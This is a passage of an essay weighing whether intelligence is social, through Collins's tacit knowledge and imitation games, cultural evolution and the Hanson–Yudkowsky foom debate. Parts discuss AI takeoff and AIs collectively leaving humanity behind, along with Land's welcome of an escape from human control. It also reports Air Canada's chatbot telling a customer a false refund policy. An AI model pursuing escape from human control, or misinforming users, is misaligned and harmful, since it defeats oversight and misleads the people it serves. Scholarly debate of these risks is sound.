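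The regress is a real problem for a program made of explicit rules. It doesn't follow that only a creature with a body and needs can escape it, because a system might also escape by learning from examples. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, further argues that sensors and motors would not give a machine a body, since embodiment is "a history of relations with an environment". That may be right, but people with such histories have written an enormous amount about what matters to them, and a machine can learn from it.

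### People and a photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied what happened when a machine had to work out what people were doing. Customers had found one of Xerox's large photocopiers too complicated, so researchers attached a computer to guide them. The user described the job, the computer chose a plan for it, and the screen gave instructions one step at a time. Suchman asked first-time users to work in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing, and she filmed them. She published the results in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987).

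Her transcripts have one column for the users' actions that the machine could detect and another for those it could not. The second column is much fuller. The users read instructions aloud, argued about what they meant, pointed at parts and wondered why nothing was happening. The machine detected little more than button presses and the opening and closing of covers. When the screen repeated an instruction, users could not tell whether they should do the same thing for the next page or had just done it wrong. At other times they had made a mistake, but the machine carried on because their action happened to fit the plan in another way, and nobody noticed until later.

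Suchman concluded that plans do not control what people do the way a program controls a computer. Canoeists may plan a route through rapids from the bank, but once in the water they rely on skill and respond to the current. The plan helps them start from a good position.

Her study concerned one machine with few sensors and a fixed set of plans. Current AI agents read the result of each command before choosing the next, so part of the criticism does not apply to them. The rest still does, because an agent that reorganises a company's files can read the files but has no information about last week's argument over who owns them. But this is a limit on the agent's information, which supports the dependence claim better than the constitutive one.

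### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins has developed the constitutive claim further than anyone else by studying working scientists. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put, or cannot put, into explicit rules. Collins divides it into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is unstated only because of how people happen to deal with each other. In the 1970s Collins followed scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser from circuit diagrams. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a common mistake. A capacitor in the laser was about as big as a car battery, so people naturally stood it on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit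 of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, and could succeed without knowing why this mattered. Later somebody worked out the reason and wrote it down.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge comes from the limits of the human body and brain. People cannot balance a bicycle by calculating, because they think too slowly, but a fast enough machine might. Collins therefore disagrees with Dreyfus here and does not see bodily skill in itself as an obstacle for machines.

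*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and on Collins's account an individual can get it only by living in one. A soldier can salute correctly by making the same movement every time, but a greeting has to change with the occasion, and the wrong one may come across as a joke or an insult. According to the summary of a 2007 paper in *Publications*, the research group's list of its work at Cardiff University, "known and foreseeable machines" cannot acquire this sort of knowledge.

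Scientists rely on it too. Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor arguing that the standard detectors could not work. One of them called it "professionally done", but none intended to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper looked to them like typical work by an opponent of relativity. Collins and Thorne think no statistical measure could replace this judgement, because a rule that filtered out everything unusual would also filter out every new idea. Their argument is reasonable, but physicists also lose some good ideas this way, and two of those Collins asked admitted they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein.

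### Learning a practice by talking about it

Collins and Dreyfus both thought that computers lacked something essential, but they disagreed about what it was. Dreyfus held that understanding chairs requires a body that can sit. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, recall a counterexample from the AI pioneer Douglas Lenat: Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been almost completely disabled from birth and yet, by Sacks's account, spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat that such a body was not necessary. He suggested that a lion cub that could speak could grow up among people and learn to talk about chairs as they do, even though its legs are not suited to sitting in them. The word gets its meaning from a community in which most members can sit, and a member who cannot sit can learn it from the others' talk. Collins still thought that computers could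 not be intelligent, because nobody could socialise them.

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans use the term *interactional expertise* for the ability to talk expertly about a practice without being able to do it. They tested it with an imitation game adapted from Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge types questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the judge's group and answers honestly, while the other belongs to a different group and pretends to be a member of the judge's. The judge makes up the questions, usually six to eight (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021, *The Modified Imitation Game*), and then says who is pretending.

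If people can learn a practice by talking about it, people who spend their lives among another group should be best at passing as members of it. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour every day, but few people ever talk to anyone with perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without a reference note. According to Cardiff University's summary of the 2006 experiments, judges could not tell colour-blind people from those who see colour normally, whereas people without perfect pitch could not pass as having it. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, gives a pass rate of 86 per cent for blind people pretending to be sighted and 13 per cent for sighted people pretending to be blind.

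Collins also played the game himself. He had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists without doing any physics. A physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist, and nine more physicists compared the answers. Seven could not tell who had written which answers, and the other two took Collins for the physicist. It helped Collins that the rules banned mathematical questions, that nobody asked about personal matters such as who had supervised his doctorate, and that the researchers removed obvious signs of style from the answers.

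The group experiments used small numbers of people. Arsal and colleagues add that in the test with blind people, some participants served as judge in one round and respondent in another, but the analysis treated their results as independent. They accept that this may have been adequate for studying the social nature of knowledge. To study the psychology of expertise, they ran a version in which eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once honestly and once pretending. A new set of judges assessed the descriptions one at a time. This version also produced evidence that people acquire this kind of expertise by spending time with the group that has it.

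Collins and Evans also conjectured that somebody who had been blind and in a wheelchair since birth could in principle come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, just by talking at length with players, and that no purely verbal test could tell the two apart. They first based this on Sacks's account of Madeleine. They did not really believe the conjecture and began the tests with blind people to find where it failed, but they found no such point. They have since qualified it, because severe limitations from birth might affect how the brain develops.

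Collins argues that someone can reach a full verbal understanding of tennis without playing it. If he is right, language models could have that understanding even though they have never held a racket. In an exchange listed by Cardiff University, the philosopher Evan Selinger challenged Collins to show how a disembodied entity could become fluent in any language. Language models are now a fairly good answer to that challenge, though Collins did not have them in mind.

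But the experiments don't prove that models understand. Every participant had grown up among people who answered and corrected them. A model learns mainly from text that others wrote to each other, and gets only a little correction from the people who rate its answers. Collins and Evans also think this kind of fluency is parasitic on practice. If nobody played tennis, there would be no tennis talk to learn, and somebody cut off from players would gradually lose the language.

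### What Collins has said about language models

In the 2016 paper, Collins complained about fictional robots that speak perfectly, because in real computing "fluent speech is a distant dream". *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) reviews a later book in which Collins argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had not brought human-like AI close. ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins 2024) describes "startling improvements in language handling", but also says that the models have no moral compass and make things up as fluently as they state facts.

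Collins and Thorne call the success of these systems a triumph for the sociology of knowledge, because neural networks come much closer than earlier programs to being embedded in human society. They now accept that a machine could be socialised. A model might one day join a community of physicists and learn from their conversations, if its exposure to them were structured like a human newcomer's apprenticeship. But they argue that models currently have only the written record, while new science begins as talk within small groups of people who trust each other. On their account, models seem to get cleverer because people keep writing down the answers, so "the 'intelligence'" is "in the humans".

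Collins and Thorne base a test of this on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, which Collins and Thorne attribute to online discussion of Fraser's example or to developers who corrected the answer by hand.

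In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tried a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the contestants are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models tested recommended switching to win the car. All ten people whose answers the researchers kept said a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and needs no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with the first box, because it contains a goat two times in three.

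The comparison was unfair. Collins and Thorne had just explained the ordinary puzzle and its solution to the people, who could guess that a second version with an apocalypse in it was meant to have a different answer. The models got no such hint. Collins and Thorne also discarded four of the fourteen human replies, including a bare "yes", the likely answer from someone who ignored the apocalypse. Still, none of the 20 models mentioned the goats' value, though some might have been expected to with a fairer design.

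Another of their examples counts against them. Collins invented a version in which the doors are opaque but the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". The nearest precedent was Fraser's glass doors, so the model had apparently applied the general point to a case that nobody had discussed, which most people would call a sign of understanding.

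They predicted that models would solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, once people had discussed it. This makes their theory hard to test, because a model's later success on the same puzzle would support it. Only puzzles that nobody has written about can provide evidence, and each can do so only for a short time.

### Giving and asking for reasons

Philosophers in the tradition of Hegel base the constitutive claim on what it takes to mean something. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom argues that a person who says "that's red" differs from a parrot trained to make the same sound when it sees something red because the person takes on a commitment. Anyone who says that a ball is red is committed to its being coloured, may not add that it is green all over, and owes others a reason if they object. Speakers keep score of what each of them is committed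 to and entitled to say. The parrot does not understand "red" because it cannot tell what follows from calling something red or what would count against it.

On this account meaning is social, because it depends on at least two parties keeping track of each other's commitments. But it doesn't matter what the parties are made of. A machine that could take on commitments, defend them and hold others to theirs would count as a speaker.

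Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher and former systems engineer, applies this idea in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). "Spirit" translates Hegel's *Geist*, a mind that a community shares and develops over time. Negarestani imagines an automaton called Kanzi, named after a bonobo that learned to communicate with symbols, and gives it one ability after another until it can think about an objective world. To do so, it needs a language, and therefore a community. In a conversation with Negarestani at the book's launch, his editor Robin Mackay sums up Hegel's insight as the idea that intelligence "does not belong to the individual but always implies a community".

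Moynihan (2019), in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, compares the book to Immanuel Kant's account of enlightenment as coming of age. On this view, nobody is born with a mind, just as nobody is born an adult. Having a mind is an achievement that requires learning to answer for one's judgements. This also applies to artificial minds, and the book sets out a curriculum for educating one.

Negarestani uses German idealism to criticise the picture of superintelligence as a detached mind that pursues a fixed goal, whereas other critics sometimes accuse believers in superintelligence of being secret idealists themselves. In Moynihan's terms, the dispute is over whether intelligence is "the power to be correct" or "mere power". The machine in Bostrom's well-known example, which turns the world into paperclips, would have mere power. It could not ask whether paperclips were worth making, so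 for Negarestani it would fall short of intelligence. Moynihan traces fears about such "maximisers" to Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to ends.

This does not work as an argument against the fears, because a machine that could turn people into paperclips would be just as dangerous if it lacked intelligence in the full sense. Negarestani would need to show that a system unable to question its goals would also be bad at reaching them. He does say that adding more learning algorithms cannot produce standards for judging and revising beliefs, but the debates Evans and colleagues found inside reasoning models count against this. Brandom could reply that nobody in such a debate is answerable to anyone else, but the models do revise their conclusions, and their answers improve.

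Negarestani's position is easily confused with that of Nick Land, a British philosopher whose work in the 1990s influenced Negarestani's early writing. Both expect intelligence to go beyond present-day humanity, and both reject Bostrom's thesis that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Land rejects it because he thinks a system devoted to making itself more intelligent will outcompete systems that use their intelligence for anything else. He thinks capitalism is already such a process, and he welcomes the prospect that it will escape human control. Negarestani thinks that improvement needs a standard of better and worse, and that only beings who answer to one another for their reasons can have such a standard.

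### What machines were supposed to be unable to do

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He thought programs could handle the more formal ones, at least in part, but not the fourth, which included translating ordinary language, solving riddles and recognising varied patterns. Neural networks now do all of these well, but without rules written by a programmer. That partly vindicates Dreyfus, since decades of attempts to write such rules produced far worse results.

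The brothers' later forecast was less accurate. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they doubted that a neural network could learn to generalise as people do unless it had a human-like body and shared human needs, desires and emotions. Language models have no bodies and, as far as anyone knows, no needs, but they can explain why it matters that a racehorse is allergic to goldenrod.

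In a 1997 paper, Collins also proposed a simple test for computers, which was to correct damaged passages of print as well as a person could. He argued that this takes a lot of tacit knowledge of language. People now use language models as copy editors.

The most direct evidence comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Judges picked Meta's Llama 3.1, which had the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chat program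 from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

This test has almost the same design as Collins's imitation game, with a machine as the pretender, and the machine did better than chance. But the judges were students and online volunteers, mostly making small talk. Without instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 was taken for the human only 36 per cent of the time, so part of its success came from people telling it how to behave. Fooling a stranger for five minutes is also much easier than answering seven technical questions for expert judges. The result still refutes the idea that a machine outside society could not talk like a member of it.

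### Whether the claim about meaning predicts anything

Someone can accept all this and still say that the models don't mean what they write. If that makes no difference to what the models do, it is irrelevant to forecasts, and Legg and Hutter were right to ignore it. But the critics discussed here have made a few claims that could still turn out true or false.

Collins and Evans's idea that fluency is parasitic implies that models cut off from human talk should get worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before, and found that they got worse with each generation. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in the training data prevented most of the decline. So the prediction holds for models that learn only by imitation, but not for those that can also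 learn from automatic checks on their answers.

Collins and Thorne make a bolder prediction, that "LLMs fail" when a question goes beyond what people have written. In this general form it is already false, because in 2026 AI systems proved several famous open conjectures whose proofs nobody had written down. They do make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology, and mathematics with computer-checked proofs seems to fit too. They define the exception by how far researchers agree, which anyone can check before machines succeed in a field, so it is not an excuse made after the fact. A fair test of the prediction would therefore be a field whose experts still disagree about what counts as good evidence.

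Brandom's version predicts more about responsibility than about ability. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's rules did not allow. When Moffatt brought a claim, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. As Brandom's account would suggest, the airline had made the commitment even though the chatbot produced the words.

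Courts could decide otherwise, and people could start holding machines to their word. The same program would then become a speaker in Brandom's sense without any change in its abilities. Brandom can accept this, because a banknote can also lose its value without any change in the paper. But if a program's status can change while its abilities stay the same, a machine that nobody recognises as a speaker could still be better than people at science, business or war.

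## The case that human intelligence is accumulated culture

People outdo every other animal at science, business and war. Researchers who study cultural evolution attribute this mainly to cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent. They think the usual explanation, that people have better brains, accounts for only part of this success.

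In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers began to gather and grind it themselves. They ate a great deal of it, grew weaker and died. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha's way of preparing it probably removed most of the enzyme. The Yandruwandha had inherited a recipe that worked, although they knew nothing about vitamins, and the explorers could not reinvent it in time.

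### The collective brain

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, call the network of minds that keeps and improves such knowledge a "collective brain". They think natural selection enlarged the human brain mainly for learning from other people, and much less for solving problems alone. Culture also makes individuals cleverer. Many societies once counted "one, two, three, many". A child who has learned fractions can solve problems that the cleverest people in those societies could not have solved. Even scores on abstract pattern puzzles, supposedly the part of an IQ test that culture does not affect, have risen steeply in rich countries over the past century.

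On this theory, a large population invents more because more people have lucky accidents and bright ideas. It is also less likely to lose a craft when the few people who know it die. Contact between people matters because most inventions combine older ones, and a varied population has more to combine. But too much contact can lead everyone to pursue the same design. In 1900 more than a third of the cars made in the United States were electric. Ford's Model T beat them on price and range from 1908, carmakers went on to improve petrol cars, and electric ones nearly vanished for a century. A more divided population might have kept working on both.

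In 2014, Muthukrishna and colleagues tested how access to more teachers affects the passing on of skills. Volunteers learned to tie rock-climbing knots, or to copy a picture with photo-editing software, and then taught the next group, and so on for ten generations. Some learners had access to more teachers than others. By the end, the worst performer with many teachers did better than the best performer with few.

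Henrich and Muthukrishna find the same pattern in American history. Patents per person doubled in US counties in the two decades after a railway arrived. Railway companies presumably preferred places they expected to grow, so contact may explain only part of the increase. The effects of a 1924 law restricting immigration from eastern and southern Europe are better evidence, since the law's purpose had nothing to do with invention. In the 36 fields where eastern Europeans had been active, patenting fell by two-thirds, and patenting by native-born Americans fell by 62 per cent.

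Comparisons with apes suggest that people are unusual mainly in their ability to learn. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68 per cent on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution, the children scored 74 per cent and the chimpanzees 36. The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the apes lived in captivity and, unlike the children, were tested by another species, which could have lowered their social scores in particular.

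The evidence on population size is more controversial. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing tool that ten Pacific island societies had at early contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The relation between population and tools was loose. The Trobriand Islands had 19 kinds for 8,000 people, while Yap had 43 for fewer than 5,000. Krist Vaesen and colleagues replied in 2016 that studies of hunter-gatherers had mostly found no such relation, and that population size does not explain the growth of technology in prehistory. Henrich had argued that Tasmanians lost bone tools and fishing after rising seas cut their small population off from Australia. Critics answer that the Tasmanians may have stopped needing them.

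The evidence for the importance of contact and variety is good, while the evidence for population size is weaker. The individual brain still matters. Culture explains why two groups of people with the same brains can differ so much, but a chimpanzee raised in a human home never learns to read. A machine that learned better than people do might learn far more from the same libraries.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's replies

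In a 2017 essay, Chollet used the cultural account to argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible. MIRI published Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage reply.

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that Legg and Hutter also had to deal with. Yudkowsky replied with an example about predicting coin tosses. One program always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, which is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. A second program uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads in a row, it gives heads a probability of 5/6, and it will adjust to any biased coin. But if the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, its probability for heads will settle on 1/3 and it will never detect the pattern, which a person spots at once. The second program handles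 more kinds of sequence than the first, and a person handles more than the second. This answers Chollet, because a predictor can be more general than another without being good at every conceivable problem.

Chollet then argued that a brain can do very little without the right upbringing. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that human children normally have other humans around, so evolution did not favor brains that could manage without them. Engineers can build things that evolution did not, such as cars, even though no animal has wheels. He saw no strong reason why a general AI could not teach itself to reason from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero had taught itself Go. Yudkowsky is right that the inference from children to machines fails, but the most capable general systems built since 2017 have all started from an enormous quantity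 of human writing.

Chollet also argued that if brains determined what people can achieve, people with exceptionally high IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are nearly alike. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's or ten thousand times faster, so his career is little guide to what such a brain could do. Similarly, nobody could have predicted the Moon landings by studying the cleverest chimpanzees.

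Yudkowsky did not dispute the history behind Chollet's central premise, that civilisation does the inventing, but he doubted that many minds add up very efficiently. His example was a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online and had four strong young players to advise them. The game supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because Kasparov had learned in Soviet chess schools from the work of generations of masters. It shows that one person can beat a crowd if he has absorbed more of a culture than they have.

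Finally, Chollet argued that self-improving loops are common and do not explode. Scientists use their results to make better instruments, yet he thought physics had advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy, also such a loop, has grown exponentially. He largely agreed with Chollet about recent science, but he blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. This is his least convincing answer. He gives no evidence that bureaucracy is the cause, and discoveries may also have slowed because the easy ones came first.

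Yudkowsky claimed only that Chollet had not ruled out an intelligence explosion, and that seems right. Chollet needed to show that machines would depend on the rest of civilisation as heavily as people do, but most of his evidence was about people.

### One system or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) goes further into that question. It collects blog posts, most of them from late 2008, in which Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued over whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow everyone else. ("Foom" is slang for such a takeoff.)

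Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a firm that improves its own tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson concluded that a few deep insights are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

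Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was weak because it left out the most important part, the people. Suppose a team makes 1 per cent of the progress it relies on and the rest of the world makes the other 99. If the team becomes 50 per cent more productive, total progress rises by only half a per cent. An AI that did the research itself could bring much more of the work inside the loop.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson compared minds to cities. Someone could design a city with better roads and subways than New York's, but few people would move there, because New York's value lies in what has accumulated in it. He thought an AI would likewise need a vast amount of knowledge, and that developers who shared theirs would outpace anyone working alone. Yudkowsky replied that human and chimpanzee brains have nearly the same parts, so a fairly small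 change in design must have made an enormous difference. He added that a better design might also acquire knowledge faster, as the scientific method helped people do. He expected AIs of different designs to find it very hard to exchange what they had learned.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Language models needed a vast amount of human knowledge, as Hanson expected. But he had admired Cyc, a project in which people entered that knowledge by hand. A general learning method trained on raw text worked far better, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Hanson was closer to right about exchange between AIs. Models from different companies can communicate in plain English, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has improved the reasoning of Meta's Llama models by training them on text generated by its own model, R1.

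Hanson argued from history that pioneers have gained less from each great transition than from the one before. The first people with modern brains replaced nearly all their rivals. Early farmers did not, because their neighbours learned to farm too, and invading farmers made up only about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population in the places he cites. Britain started the Industrial Revolution without gaining much on the rest of western Europe. As ideas become easier to copy, their inventors have less time to exploit them alone.

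That is a reason to doubt that one AI will leave all the others behind, but Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs could share improvements among themselves and, as a group, leave humanity behind. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and markets to keep the peace with each other, and could not easily destroy people protected by the same institutions. Yudkowsky thought those institutions work largely because most people have a sense of honour, which machines might lack.

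### Libraries, markets and corporations

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think the whole debate misdescribes present-day AI. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and deny that the models are on their way to becoming intelligent agents. A market price sums up a great deal of information about who wants what, and a buyer can use it without knowing the details. On their account, a language model does something similar for text, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

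One of the group, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), argues that ideas can pass from one mind to another only through something outside both, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. He counts a technology as cultural if it changes that process, as printing did, and describes language models as a new form of information retrieval. *AI as social technology* (2026), which he wrote with the political scientist Henry Farrell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, holds that the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Markets and bureaucracies already let people solve problems that no individual could understand, and they often look monstrous to the people who fare worst under them.

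Farrell and Gopnik's group accept that an artificial system could in principle form new beliefs and goals as people do, but in 2025 they thought every existing system was very far from doing so. Their description of AI as a social technology fits a model that has only learned to predict text, but it fits less well when the model has also learned by reinforcement, because it can then be rewarded for solutions that nobody wrote down. Something can also be both a social technology and an agent, as a company is when it organises information and people but also signs contracts, pursues aims and outlives its founders.

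Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, goes further. In a November 2025 talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things that individuals cannot. One of his examples was the Japanese practice of *kaizen*, in which factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process and the workers used it to improve their own parts of it. Weyl thinks AI should extend relationships of this kind. He thinks an AI separated from people would not be very useful, and would be dangerous because it would lack the feedback that keeps it stable.

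Weyl has a point under the definitions that compare superintelligence with individual people. But this is not very reassuring, because people have often failed to control corporations and states. These institutions also depend on staff who think at human speed and can refuse orders, so a system that worked as well as a large corporation without employing anyone would be new.

### The debate inside a model

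Evans and colleagues share this view of history but expect much faster change. They describe language, writing and law as earlier intelligence explosions, each of which created a larger social unit that could think. In the next one, eight billion people would work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent facing a hard problem could create copies of itself to argue about it. The whole system would grow "like a city", a comparison Hanson had used. Evans and colleagues want digital versions of courts and markets to keep it in order, with AI systems in one branch of government checking those in another.

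Their main evidence, the debates inside reasoning models, comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same bases. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect signs of conversation in the written reasoning, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with a human rater's.

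After allowing for length, R1's text was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain a question followed by an answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a switch to another point of view. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. The judge also identified separate "voices" in the text. On one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic that kept checking the assumptions. R1's text contained more internal disagreement when the problem was harder.

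To test whether the conversation helped with reasoning, Kim and colleagues examined the internals of a smaller model, the version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They found an internal pattern that is active when the model processes words such as "Oh!" in a conversation, and strengthened it while the model played a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. When they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent.

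In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same game and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and it began to question and contradict itself more often, although it was not rewarded for doing so. The researchers then gave some models preliminary training on dialogues in which several characters solved a problem together, and others on monologues that solved the same problems correctly. Early in the training that followed, at step 40, the Qwen model trained on dialogues scored about 38 per cent and the one trained on monologues scored 28. The gap was wider with a small Llama model, at 40 per cent against 18 after 150 steps.

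These effects are large, but much of what the judge counted as conversation is also part of any search for an answer. For example, it counted a model writing something like "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives. Someone checking a sum alone would also score on that measure, and a chess program does the same thing without words when it examines a move and rejects it.

The experiments are also consistent with this reading. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern made the model check its results far more often. Strengthening a random conversational pattern helped too, but only by about 4 points more than a random unconversational one. So most of the large gain from the "Oh!" pattern probably came from something specific to surprise, such as a tendency to stop and look again. Qwen also changed perspective less often as it improved at the game, as expected if it was doing so to search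 for a solution. Against this reading, Kim and colleagues estimate that extra checking, backtracking and planning account for only a small part of the gain from the "Oh!" pattern. Their best evidence that conversation itself matters is the comparison of dialogues with monologues, which would be stronger if it had included monologues that backtracked as often as the dialogues did.

Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the models' reasoning is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. They mention theories on which human thought is conversation that people have learned to carry on silently. Even if thinking began that way, a thinker may not need company now. The models learned from text full of human arguments, so it is unsurprising that they search for answers in that style. If a model trained without any conversations still reasoned in dialogue, that would be much better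 evidence that reasoning is social by nature.

Petter Holme, a network scientist who admires Evans's work, has other doubts about the essay. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), he points out that groups can also be collectively stupid. He cites the diminishing returns from spending on science as a sign that collective intelligence does not keep growing with group size. He suggests that intelligence and stupidity may now roughly cancel out, in which case AI agents trained on human knowledge would face the same limit as people, but he says nobody yet knows which account is true. He also warns against arguing from human society at all, since commercial pressure may soon make AI agents very unlike people. He warns too against trusting promises of a breakthrough from those with an interest in it. The essay's three authors all give Google as an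 affiliation.

Research on collective brains gives Holme some support. Groups that are too closely connected tend to settle on a poor solution, and a million copies of one model in constant contact would be as connected and uniform as a group can be.

### If machines can inherit everything

The strongest reply to the cultural account accepts nearly all of it, but argues that if culture made people powerful, machines that can copy what they learn should accumulate culture faster and become more powerful still. Yudkowsky made this point against Chollet in 2017, and Genewein and colleagues also find it plausible. Machines do well on most of the conditions that Henrich and Muthukrishna list. The exception is variety, which developers could increase by deliberately training models differently from one another.

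Culture also has to find out which ideas work, however, and copying doesn't help with that. Someone had to eat badly prepared nardoo before anyone could know that the preparation mattered. Kaj Sotala, who wrote a summary of the debate for Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, gives a formula for the effect of such slow steps, borrowed from computer engineering. If a fraction f of the work becomes n times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

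$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

Suppose thinking takes 80 per cent of the time needed to improve a medicine and trials on patients take the other 20. Thinking a thousand times faster would then make the whole process only about five times faster. In a subject such as mathematics, where a computer can do the checking, nearly all of the process could be sped up and the gain could be enormous.

The formula assumes that people keep working the same way, and Yudkowsky thinks they would not. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but whose computers did not, and guessed that they might make progress 50 times faster, partly by choosing smaller experiments. If they did not change how they worked, they could reach that speed only if thinking had taken up about 98 per cent of the work. Nobody has comparable figures for medicine or farming, and Yudkowsky's reply holds only to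 the extent that thought can replace slow trials.

If the cultural account is right, later evidence should show that groups of varied AI systems do better than the same number of copies of the best one. Improvements should come from many developers and users, so that no company stays far ahead for long. Models should be least reliable on subjects people have written least about. Farrell and colleagues also expect this, because a model trained for good average performance does worst on rare cases.

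Supporters of this view disagree about what machines will do without people. Farrell and colleagues would expect large models on their own to rearrange what humans already know, whereas Evans and colleagues expect societies of agents to produce a culture that keeps growing. Both groups would find it hard to explain a single system that advanced in many fields at once with little new help from people or other systems.

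## The case that AI is organised labour and infrastructure

Materialist critics of superintelligence start from the fact that knowledge produces nothing until somebody pays people to use it. They ask who does the work, who divides it up and who owns the machines that take it over. The fullest recent version of their argument is *The Eye of the Master* (2023), by Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University in Venice. He argues that computer programs have always copied the way people organise their work, even when their designers said they were copying the brain, and that the idea of AI becoming autonomous is "pure fantasy".

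### Pins and logarithms

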